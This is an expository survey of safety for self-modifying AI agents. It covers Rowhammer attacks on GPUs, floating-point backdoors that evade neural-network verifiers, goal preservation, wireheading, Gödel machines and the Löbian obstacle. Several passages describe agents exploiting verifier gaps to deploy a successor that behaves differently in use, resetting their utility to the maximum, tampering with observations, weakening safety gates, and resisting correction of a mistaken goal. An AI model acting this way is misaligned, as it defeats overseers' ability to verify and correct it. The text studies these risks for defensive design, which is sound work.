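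Rowhammer attacks change data in memory chips, which store each bit as a tiny electric charge. Repeatedly accessing one row of cells makes charge leak from the rows beside it, until some of their bits flip. The attacker needs to access only memory they are allowed to use, so the kernel's memory protection does not stop them.

*GPUHammer* (2025) extended the attack to the memory of an NVIDIA GPU, the kind of processor that runs most large neural networks, and cut models' accuracy by up to 80 per cent. A few bit flips can be enough because a single flip can greatly change a weight. In the standard 16-bit format, flipping the first bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Three later attacks used bit flips to alter the tables that control access to memory, and so took over the whole computer.

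These early attacks produced between 16 and 758 bit flips per gigabyte. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models. Memory chips try to detect rows that a program opens unusually often, so attackers also open decoy rows. Earlier attacks on GPUs opened the decoys as often as the rows that caused the flips. Lin and colleagues worked out when the chip checks for frequently opened rows, and between checks they opened mostly the rows that cause flips.

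NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with each small block of data so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware changes the wrong bit and continues. Lin and colleagues recorded 387 double flips and two triple flips with error correction off. With it on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on one GPU and still gained full control of the system. They could exploit even a detected double flip, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down and their program could use the corrupted data during that time.

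The attacker in these experiments needs only permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU. An AI agent that writes and runs its own GPU code has that permission, so a designer has to consider the agent itself as a possible attacker.

Some processors also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. In 2021 engineers at Facebook traced missing files to a processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1<sup>53</sup> as 0 instead of 156. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty cores in every several thousand machines. One core encrypted data wrongly but reversed its own error when decrypting, so the data was readable on that core and gibberish on any other. A gate that runs its checker twice on such a core might get the same wrong verdict both times.

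### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Proofs about neural networks can fail even if every chip works as designed. A verifier for networks typically tries to prove that a small change to an input, such as a slightly different shade in some pixels, never changes the network's answer. The proof treats the network's weights as real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round off the rest. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in 64-bit arithmetic:

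$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0,\qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1.$$

The first sum loses the 1 because 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the machine processes at once, and on some systems it changes from run to run.

Good verifiers account for rounding so that the interval they calculate is certain to contain the exact real-number result. The deployed network's rounded result may still fall outside that interval. In one of Szász and colleagues' constructions, a neuron adds up 512 ones, then adds 2<sup>53</sup> and subtracts it again. This order gives 512, which is also the exact answer, so the verifier's interval contains only 512. If the machine starts with 2<sup>53</sup> instead, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and subtracting 2<sup>53</sup> leaves 0.

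They hid neurons of this kind in a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that an unexpected sum would change its answers. With one of these backdoors, accuracy on the same processor and software was 98.11 per cent when the network handled one image at a time and 0.11 per cent when it handled ten. They then tried ten set-ups of well-known verifiers. All ten caught this backdoor but missed two others, one that depended on numerical precision and the one with 512 ones. None of the eight environments they tested triggered the backdoor with 512 ones, so it shows a gap in the proofs but has not been demonstrated as an attack. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown that floating-point error could produce counterexamples to the results of two verifiers.

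An agent that designs its own successor could exploit rounding differences so that the successor behaves well in the verifier but differently in use. To prevent this, developers can fix the precision and order of every operation and have the verifier follow exactly the same steps. They can also use fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit. A system that accepts a successor only with a checked proof mostly avoids the problem, because its proof checker works with exact symbols.

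### Circuits that depend on physics

Fixing the order of operations still assumes a digital machine, in which every voltage counts as either 0 or 1. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm to configure a 10-by-10 block of cells on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone without a clock to time them. Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip, and after a few thousand generations the algorithm found a circuit that worked almost perfectly. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit did worse when he held them at a constant value, and also when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

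The circuit relied on electrical effects that the chip's digital description leaves out, as Bird and Layzell's accidental radio did a few years later. Thompson's algorithm was not designed to look for such effects, but found them because each candidate was scored on the physical chip. With scores from a digital simulation, it would have had no way to favour designs that depend on them. An agent that improves its code by measuring how well it runs on real hardware could also come to favour code that depends on such effects. Designers can reduce this risk by scoring rewrites in a simulation, although this also rules out improvements that the simulation cannot represent.

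### Longer proofs and spare machines

Joining the proofs for different layers can reduce the number of assumptions. Chlipala (2018), in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, points out that the descriptions between layers then no longer have to be trusted. A proof about software alone relies on a formal description of the processor's instructions, which could contain mistakes. If the processor is also proved to implement that description, the combined theorem only has to state which bytes go in and which come out. A mistake in the description that affects the result would make one of the two proofs fail. CakeML's developers have connected their compiler to a small verified processor in this way.

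Chlipala also wants the theorems to include the time of each observable action, so that the model covers attacks like Spectre. Researchers have since proved secrecy at every clock cycle for a complete cryptographic system, including both its software and its processor. These results concern small, specially designed processors. Nobody has done the same for a GPU, and even a complete proof about a chip's design would not show that the factory built the chip correctly. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed chips, which would run only code with a valid proof, also depend on correct manufacturing.

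Redundancy helps with hardware faults that no proof about a design can exclude, but as with two proof checkers, the benefit depends on the machines' errors being independent. If a hardware fault makes one machine accept a bad rewrite with probability one in a billion, the chance that it accepts at least one of a million bad rewrites is about one in a thousand. If two independent machines must both accept a rewrite, that chance falls to about one in a trillion.

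Requiring two machines to agree before approving a rewrite is better here than a majority vote among three, because a needless rejection only leaves the agent unchanged. But a single cause, such as a design flaw in both chips, could also make both machines wrongly accept a rewrite. If the chance of that is one in a trillion per rewrite, the total risk over a million rewrites is about one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, and adding more machines of the same kind would not reduce it.

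The machines therefore need different processors, memory and software. Lean already offers some variety in software. De Moura describes a command that checks a proof with several kernels, including one whose memory allocator stops the program if it detects corrupted memory. Running the kernels on one computer protects against a bug in any single kernel, but much less against a faulty core or an attacker who can flip bits. The gate also has to make sure it installs the same code that the checkers accepted. It can compare checksums to catch bit flips that happen after the check, but the comparison also runs on hardware that can fail.

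The remaining assumptions are about physical objects: that the chips match their designs, that they stay within their temperature and voltage limits, that their faults are independent, and that nothing outside the model affects them. The seL4 developers say these assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than the proof itself. Engineers can test the assumptions only by measurement, and have to keep measuring because a core that worked when new can start to fail with age.

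## When an agent keeps the goal it was given

Verified code on reliable hardware can stop a faulty rewrite from changing an agent's goal by accident, but an agent might also change its goal on purpose. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that it usually would not. He lists goal preservation as one of several "drives", tendencies that a capable AI will have unless its designers counteract them.

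Suppose the register agent, whose goal is a sum of 8 and a product of 12, could change the 12 to 15. Its successor would then write 3 and 5. But the agent makes this choice while it still has the old goal, which gives 3 and 5 a score of −1,000, so it leaves the 12 alone. More generally, compare two successors with the same abilities and beliefs, one that maximises the agent's present utility function $U$ and one that maximises some other function $U'$:

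$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{successor maximises }U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{successor maximises }U'].$$

The first successor looks for the actions with the highest expected $U$, and the second finds them only if they also maximise $U'$. Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

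For the argument to hold, the agent must foresee that its successor will act on the new goal, judge the result by its present goal, and be competent enough to compare the two futures. The stored code for its goal must also matter only through the actions it leads to. Omohundro gave three exceptions in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), where the code matters in some other way. An agent might value the time during which its stored utility function equals zero, or its utility function might take up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting parts of it. An agent might also give itself a desire for revenge and reveal it to rivals to deter attacks.

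Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge the premise that an agent judges by its present goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that rationality alone does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day without pressing it. She works towards her goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second, so on their view she never fails to pursue a goal she has. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and must keep the goal to get one.

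The critic is right if wanting a blue wall includes caring today about what the wall will look like tomorrow. An agent could lack that concern and score each day only by the goal it has that day. Southan found it plausible that real AIs will judge the future by their present goals, but said that something other than instrumental rationality would have to explain this. Judging the future by present goals is therefore a property for a designer to build into the agent and check.

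### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens with and without these premises. In their model, the agent chooses at each step *t* both an action in the world and the utility function $u_{t+1}$ it will have at the next step. In a second version, it chooses its next policy directly. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ < 1 reduces the weight of later steps, so no future has a total discounted utility above 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

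Let $h_k$ be everything that has happened in the world up to step *k*. The three kinds of agent maximise different quantities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]
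\end{aligned}$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}$ averages over futures in which the current policy keeps choosing the actions, even after a rewrite. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}$ averages over futures in which each new policy takes over, as it would in reality.

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues prove that its best plan is to switch to a function that always returns 1, since this gives it the maximum total of 1/(1 − γ) whatever it does in the world. In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it reset its own utility function by submitting a command. The agent has an incentive to do so even if it correctly predicts how it would play after the change.

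An ignorant agent judges plans by its current utility function but does not foresee that modifying itself will change its behaviour. A theorem shows that two plans that differ only in one self-modification have the same value to this agent, provided that no policy involved depends on past modifications. The agent therefore has no reason to make or avoid a harmful self-modification.

Only the realistic agent satisfies Omohundro's premises. If its first policy is optimal, then every later action it takes is worth as much, by its original utility function, as the action the first policy would have taken. The proof is by induction. Suppose this has held so far, and the agent considers a replacement policy that would lead to a worse action after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so it expects less utility from the replacement than from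 keeping the first policy, and does not install it.

In the register example, suppose the agent can change its goal now and its program writes a pair at the next step, with a 0.1 per cent chance that interference ruins the result at a cost of 1,000. The table gives the value each agent puts on its options. (Rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1 would not change any choice.)

| Agent | Keep the goal | Change the product to 15 | Change the utility to "always 20" |
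|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 18.98 | 18.98 | 20 |
| Ignorant | 18.98 | 18.98 | 18.98 |
| Realistic | 18.98 | −1,000 | Between −1,000 and 18.98 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility to always be 20 and then has no preference about what it writes. Keeping the goal would also be worth 20 if there were no risk of interference, so even a slight risk makes the rewrite more attractive. The ignorant agent expects to write 2 and 6 in every case and might choose any column. The realistic agent predicts that a successor with the product 15 would write 3 and 5. Its prediction for an "always 20" successor depends on how that successor chooses among pairs it values equally.

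Bill Hibbard had already proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but his result also holds for ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent. It does not cover situations that the agent's own choices never lead to. For example, a successor that would never choose to write 1 and 1 could still be disposed to write 3 and 5 afterwards. If a hardware fault wrote 1 and 1, it would trigger that bad behaviour.

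### What the theorem assumes about the world

The realistic agent has to know which of its actions modify it. Suppose the 12 in its goal sits in memory beside the two registers, and a write to the wrong address turns it into 15. If the agent believes this write is harmless, it is no safer than an ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues assume the agent already knows what its modifications do, and they regard replacing this assumption with an agent that learns it as an important next step.

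They also assume that a rewrite affects the utility function's output and the agent's observations only through the agent's later actions. This rules out all three of Omohundro's exceptions. Real rewrites take up memory, and other agents may notice them, so the assumption is only an approximation.

The utility functions in the model take the agent's actions and observations as input, so an agent can preserve its utility function and still defeat the function's purpose by altering what it observes. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess agent might reprogram the board to show a win, much as a register agent could tamper with its display.

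*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) considers agents that can also rewrite the standards by which they judge a rewrite. The paper proves that an update that changes how a system draws distinctions generally also changes any self-description built from those distinctions. But Perrier takes the update as given, whereas a realistic agent chooses its updates. It could replace its whole utility function, but it evaluates the replacement with the old function first. The danger Perrier describes is real for changes that bypass this evaluation.

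### Agents that are slightly less than perfect

The theorem also requires perfect optimisation, and even a small shortfall can undo it. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an ε-optimiser, an agent whose choices cost it at most ε of expected discounted utility. After it has had the chance to rewrite itself up to step *t*, the expected loss from that step onwards can be as large as

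$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

When the agent looks ahead from step 1, a loss of δ at step *t* counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. If it tolerates a loss of ε at step 1, it tolerates a loss of up to $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step *t*, capped at the most it can lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, no future can be worth more than 10, and the permitted loss reaches 10 at step 67. An agent could therefore behave perfectly for 66 steps and then install a useless successor, because the loss viewed from step 1 is 10 × 0.9<sup>66</sup>, or about 0.0096, which is within its tolerance. With γ = 0.99, the permitted loss takes roughly 900 steps to reach its maximum.

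Tětek and colleagues also considered perfect optimisers that have a slightly wrong utility function, have wrong beliefs about the world or discount the future too steeply. These agents lose value, but the limit on their loss does not grow with *t*. If γ is 0.9 and the utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, the agent loses at most 0.2 out of 10. If its beliefs about what it will observe next are wrong by at most one percentage point, it loses at most about 1.65. These agents choose the best action according to their nearly correct view, so they have no reason to install a successor that looks worse to them.

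The exponential result is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that typical agents will decline this way. They also leave out people who might notice and correct the decline. The result depends on discounting. An agent that really cares so little about step 67 loses almost nothing by its own standards. The result is a problem for designers who care about the distant future but add a discount to make planning easier.

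The comparison assumes that an agent that cannot modify itself would meet the ε standard at every step. If a fixed program had to meet the standard only at the start, it could also contain an instruction to stop working at step 67. The remedy is to reapply the standard to every successor, using the same utility function and without discounting the successor's future for starting late.

### Keeping the goal but losing the ability to learn

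An agent may keep its utility function and still become worse at learning how to satisfy it. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls the general problem the utility–learning tension. A self-modification that raises an agent's utility on the evidence it has may destroy the conditions the agent needs to learn from evidence at all.

In one example, an agent sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and can rewrite itself to use polynomials of higher degree. A polynomial of degree 99 can fit any labels on 100 different numbers, even random ones, so raising the degree can improve the fit without helping the agent classify new numbers. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree *d*, it is *d* + 1.

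Wang and colleagues consider all the families of rules that an agent could reach by rewriting itself. They prove that the agent can learn reliably from a finite sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the union of these families has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each family's VC dimension separately is not enough, because a family with one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but the union of all such families contains every possible rule.

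The proposed gate accepts a new version only if it meets two conditions. It must stay within a limited family that the designers fixed in advance, and its error on separate validation data must be lower than the old version's by at least $2\varepsilon_V+\tau$. Here $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and the factor of 2 covers measurement error in both versions. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then reduces the true error by at least $\tau$. If the error starts at 30 per cent, the best possible is 10 per cent and $\tau$ is 1 percentage point, the gate accepts at most 20 rewrites. The probability that the guarantee fails does not grow with the number of rewrites, which was the requirement in the original argument for proof.

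The guarantee assumes that all data come independently from one unchanging source, but an agent that acts on the world will usually violate this assumption. Modern neural networks also often learn well with far more capacity than such theorems allow, so a strict limit may greatly reduce performance. And an agent has a reason to weaken the gate if doing so increases its utility. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside or guarding it with another gate, but they do not claim to have solved the regress.

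*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this result to human oversight. Training on human feedback is also learning from a finite sample, so an agent that has made itself too flexible could fit a hundred corrections exactly and still behave as it did before in every other case.

### When the first goal is wrong

Goal preservation is only as desirable as the goal. Suppose the programmer meant to type 12 but typed 15. When the programmer tries to correct this, the agent predicts that its successor would write 2 and 6, which scores −1,000 under its present goal, so it resists. An agent with the right goal resists a harmful change for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that if an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that has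 stopped learning.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent that is learning values already has some, and may manipulate the learning process to protect them. If an agent's target is 15 and it has been told to adopt whatever target the programmer names next, it has a reason to get the programmer to say 15. Armstrong reports a full solution for agents that hold a probability distribution over utility functions.

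Such a distribution can help in the register example. Suppose the agent's goal is to write the pair the programmer had in mind, and it thinks the intended product is equally likely to be 12 or 15. Guessing has an expected utility of −490, doing nothing has 0, and asking first and then writing the right pair has 20. This agent welcomes a correction, because its overall goal stays the same and only its belief about the product changes. The goal has to refer to what the programmer meant before the conversation, since otherwise the agent could still gain by influencing the answer.

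In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that fixed top-level goals can work, because an AI's adaptable parts will find ways around its fixed ones and because human values are ambiguous and still developing. He proposes metagoals, which are goals about how the AI's other goals change. One kind steers those goals toward stability, and the other lets them keep changing at a moderate pace.

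For the first kind, Goertzel relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Let $F$ turn each state of a system into the next, and let $d$ measure the distance between states. If some number $c<1$ satisfies

$$d(F(x),F(y))\le c\,d(x,y)$$

for all states *x* and *y*, then $F$ leaves exactly one state unchanged, and repeated application leads there from any starting point (provided the space of states has no gaps). Suppose a goal is just a target number, and each rewrite moves it halfway towards 12. A target of 20 becomes 16, then 14, then 13, and approaches 12. The theorem also limits the total change to the size of the first step divided by 1 − *c*, which here is 4 ÷ ½ = 8. Goertzel applies the same idea to probability distributions over a system's possible states.

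A contraction makes an agent's goals settle, but not necessarily on the ones it started with. Every starting target ends up at 12, and a rule that moves the target halfway towards 15 would lead to 15 just as reliably. Limiting only how far the target moves per rewrite gives even less control, since a target that moves by 0.01 per rewrite can move by 10,000 in a million rewrites. In Goertzel's most flexible versions, the measure of distance can also evolve, so a change that once counted as large may later count as small. He describes his proofs as sketches, and whether a real AI's rewrites would form a contraction is an open question.

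Everitt and colleagues' theorem is also relevant to whether an agent would keep a metagoal. A realistic agent that values only a target of 20 would delete a rule that moves the target towards 12. It would keep the metagoal only if the metagoal were part of what it values, as Goertzel intends. Its designers would then have to specify the metagoal correctly the first time.

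## Accepting a rewrite only when it is proved good

A realistic agent can protect its goal only if it can tell what a successor will do before installing it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that gets this knowledge from proofs. The program may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its utility.

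### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs that share one computer. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the machine and its environment.

| What the axioms describe | In the register example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | After an instruction to write 6, the register holds 6 |
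| Starting state | The full text of the machine's own code |
| Environment | How likely another program is to overwrite the registers |
| Rewards and costs | The scores 20, 0 and −1,000, and a small charge for each step of delay |
| Utility | The total expected reward over the machine's lifetime |
| Mathematics | The rules of arithmetic and probability |

The proof searcher runs small programs called proof techniques. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier theorems, or recording the current contents of some part of memory. None of these can add an invalid step, so checking the finished proof is trivial.

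A technique can also propose a rewrite. The machine installs it if the proof ends in a target theorem of the form

$$u(\text{run the rewrite at time } t) > u(\text{keep the present code at time } t).$$

The time *t* is slightly in the future because checking takes time. If *t* has not yet passed, the machine waits until *t* and then hands control to the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

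Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might later find. Suppose a technique proposes to write 2 and 6. It can prove that this pair scores 20, that no pair scores more, and that every step of delay lowers the score. The machine can therefore prove that waiting is worth less, without predicting what its searcher would find. If delay did not lower the score, the machine might write the same pair later for the same score, and the strict inequality would fail. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any change that provably does no harm.

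Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that switching to a rewrite proved good in this way is better than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This is weaker than "globally optimal" suggests. The theorem holds relative to the utility function, the axioms, the initial searcher and the available resources, and the comparison leaves out any rewrite the searcher would never find, even a far better one. The proof is short because the theorem adds little to the condition for switching. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true, because a false axiom about the environment could give the machine a valid proof for a harmful rewrite.

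The search is impractical. Schmidhuber's searcher gives longer techniques a smaller share of its time. He proves that the total time is at most a constant multiple of what the best technique needs, but the constant can be enormous. If the language has ten instructions, a particular technique of 20 instructions gets a share of about 10<sup>−20</sup>. If that technique needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10<sup>23</sup> steps, or three million years at a billion steps per second. The machine might prove that a faster searcher is worth installing, but it would have to find that proof with the slow one. A modern AI system could replace the slow searcher from the beginning, since the optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher.

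A Gödel machine also ignores every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber accepts this limit because where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt changes based on tests when they cannot prove a benefit, and practical systems derived from the Gödel machine do the same.

### Tests in place of proofs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the target theorem with scores on coding benchmarks. Its system starts with one coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. The agent rewrites the code around the model but not the model itself. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that have high scores and have produced few new agents. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which creates a new agent.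 The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The system's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The system also beat a version in which the original agent made all the changes and another that always built on the latest agent.

The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, because a poor agent may lead to a good one several rounds later. So unlike a Gödel machine, the system doesn't require each rewrite to be an improvement. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants. This criterion is closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, which also takes into account the later rewrites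 that a rewrite makes possible.

Unlike a target theorem, which covers the machine's whole future, a benchmark covers only the tasks in it. A flaw that spoils one task in a thousand would go undetected in a hundred tests about 90 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also have to assume that an agent with a higher score is better at improving itself. They kept the code that manages the archive and chooses parents fixed. A Gödel machine has no fixed part, so the newer system is easier to control in this respect.

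*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) still requires a certificate for each rewrite, but accepts a statistical one. One part of the system proposes changes and another confirms them. The system limits the total risk for the whole series of rewrites and gives each rewrite a share. With a total of 5 per cent, for example, the first rewrite might get 2.5 per cent, the second 1.25, and so on, so that the sum never exceeds 5 however long the series runs. Later rewrites need stronger evidence, but the number of trials required grows slowly. In standard tests, this number depends on the logarithm of the permitted risk, so the twentieth rewrite would need between four and five times as many trials as the first.

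Each certificate covers only one specified measure of performance, under conditions like those of the tests, and Wu and colleagues describe their guarantees as weaker than formal proof. An agent whose goal has changed could still pass every test if the old and new goals lead to the same behaviour in all of them.

### What a parent needs to know about its successor

An agent that relies on proof faces a difficulty that these systems avoid. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They wanted agents with properties that "tile", meaning that the agent has no motive to change them in itself or its successors. The natural candidate was an agent that acts only when it has proved the action serves its goal.

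Suppose the register agent expects harder targets in future and wants to hand over to a faster successor. It can't work out in advance which pairs the successor will write, because if it could, it would not need the successor. It therefore has to trust the successor's choices in general, without predicting them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

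Let *T* be the formal system that both agents use, let Prov(*C*) mean "*T* proves *C*", and let Good(*x*, *y*) mean that a pair meets the target. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that

$$\text{successor writes }(x,y)\ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{Prov}(\mathrm{Good}(x,y)).$$

It needs to prove that

$$\text{successor writes }(x,y)\ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{Good}(x,y).$$

To get from one to the other, it has to know that whatever *T* proves about a pair is true:

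$$\mathrm{Prov}(\mathrm{Good}(x,y))\ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{Good}(x,y)\quad\text{for every pair.}$$

The designers presumably believe this, or they would have given the agent a different system. But the parent can't prove it in *T*, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, concerns any formal system *T* that includes basic arithmetic. If *T* proves "if *C* is provable, then *C*", then *T* already proves *C*. The proof uses three facts about provability:

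- **A.** If *T* proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable, because it can verify the proof.
- **B.** *T* knows that if *X* → *Y* and *X* are both provable, then so is *Y*.
- **C.** *T* knows that if *X* is provable, then "*X* is provable" is provable too.

It also uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "If this sentence is provable, then *G*," where *G* is the conclusion in the table. Gödel showed how to write such sentences in the language of arithmetic. The assumption is that *T* proves Prov(*G*) → *G*.

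| Line | What *T* proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *L* → (Prov(*L*) → *G*) | The meaning of *L* |
| 2 | Prov(*L* → (Prov(*L*) → *G*)) | Line 1 and fact A |
| 3 | Prov(*L*) → Prov(Prov(*L*) → *G*) | Line 2 and fact B |
| 4 | Prov(*L*) → (Prov(Prov(*L*)) → Prov(*G*)) | Line 3 and fact B |
| 5 | Prov(*L*) → Prov(Prov(*L*)) | Fact C |
| 6 | Prov(*L*) → Prov(*G*) | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Prov(*L*) → *G* | Line 6 and the assumption |
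| 8 | *L* | Line 7 is what *L* states |
| 9 | Prov(*L*) | Line 8 and fact A |
| 10 | *G* | Lines 7 and 9 |

The first six lines hold for any sentence *G*. Line 7 uses the assumption to replace "*G* is provable" with *G* itself, and the remaining lines follow from that.

Let *G* be the claim that 3 and 5 have sum 8 and product 12. If the parent could prove that whatever *T* proves about a pair is true, it could prove this for 3 and 5. The ten lines would then give it a proof in *T* that 3 × 5 = 12. But *T* also proves that 3 × 5 = 15, so *T* would be inconsistent, and a successor that acts on proofs in *T* could write any pair. So if *T* is consistent, the parent can't prove the step it needs.

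*T* can refute "3 × 5 = 12" by calculation, so the required step is equivalent to "*T* never proves that 3 × 5 = 12". If *T* proved this, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Under Löb's theorem, the parent can still accept any particular conclusion it has proved itself. It could check every pair before the successor writes it, but that would mean repeating the successor's work. For the registers, the parent can avoid this if the successor's code checks each pair by adding and multiplying the two numbers before writing them. The parent can then prove that every pair will be right without trusting any of the successor's proofs. This works because a short calculation settles whether a pair is good, but there is no such calculation for whether a new design will pursue the right goal for the rest of its existence.

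The obstacle also limits the Gödel machine. When people asked Schmidhuber what would stop a later rewrite from being destructive, he answered that the machine makes its first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful, taking all later ones into account. That condition is right but may be very hard to meet. If the new version will also act on proofs from the same axioms, the machine needs some reason to expect those later actions to be good, and it can't get one by proving in general that its axioms are reliable. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, but finding later rewrites sooner is an advantage only if those rewrites are good.

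The relaxed target theorem avoids part of the problem because it compares the new version with the old one. If a machine can prove that a rewrite leaves all its later actions unchanged, it can accept the rewrite without proving that those actions are good. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent can't do this, because it has to prove that its successor's actions achieve the goal. The relaxed version still doesn't help when the successor will find proofs that the old version would have missed, and finding such proofs is the main reason to build a cleverer successor. Yudkowsky called Schmidhuber's criterion for switching "underspecified" when he announced *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013).

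### Trust that runs out

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. Let $T_0$ be the original system *T*, and let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus, for each sentence, the axiom that the sentence is true if $T_0$ proves it. $T_2$ adds the same kind of axioms about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_1$ can trust a successor that uses $T_0$, because the added axioms let it go from "$T_0$ proves this action is good" to "this action is good". Löb's theorem does not apply, since these axioms are about proofs in $T_0$, not proofs in $T_1$.

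But the successor has to be weaker than its parent. An agent that starts with $T_3$ can build one that uses $T_2$, which can build one that uses $T_1$, which can build one that uses $T_0$:

$$T_3\rightarrow T_2\rightarrow T_1\rightarrow T_0.$$

Any further successor would have to use a weaker system than the one the designers began with. To make a million rewrites, an agent would have to start with $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$ or higher.

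The loss of strength can limit what an agent can prove about ordinary programs. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, and after each cut the tree grows new copies of what remains of the damaged branch. The player eventually wins, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can prove this for trees of any given height, but not for all heights at once. The next system up can, because its axioms imply that the conclusions of all those separate proofs are true. A parent that uses the stronger system could therefore certify that a program playing the game always finishes, but a successor that uses Peano arithmetic could not.

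Starting above all the finite levels does not remove the limit. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity: after 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω + ω. The system $T_\omega$ trusts $T_n$ for every finite *n*, but an agent that uses $T_\omega$ has to give its successor a particular system below $T_\omega$, such as $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$, which leaves a finite number of levels. An agent that starts at ω + ω can make one more such choice, but eventually it also has only finitely many levels left. Every chain of successors of this kind is finite because the ordinals are well-ordered, which means that no sequence of them can decrease forever.

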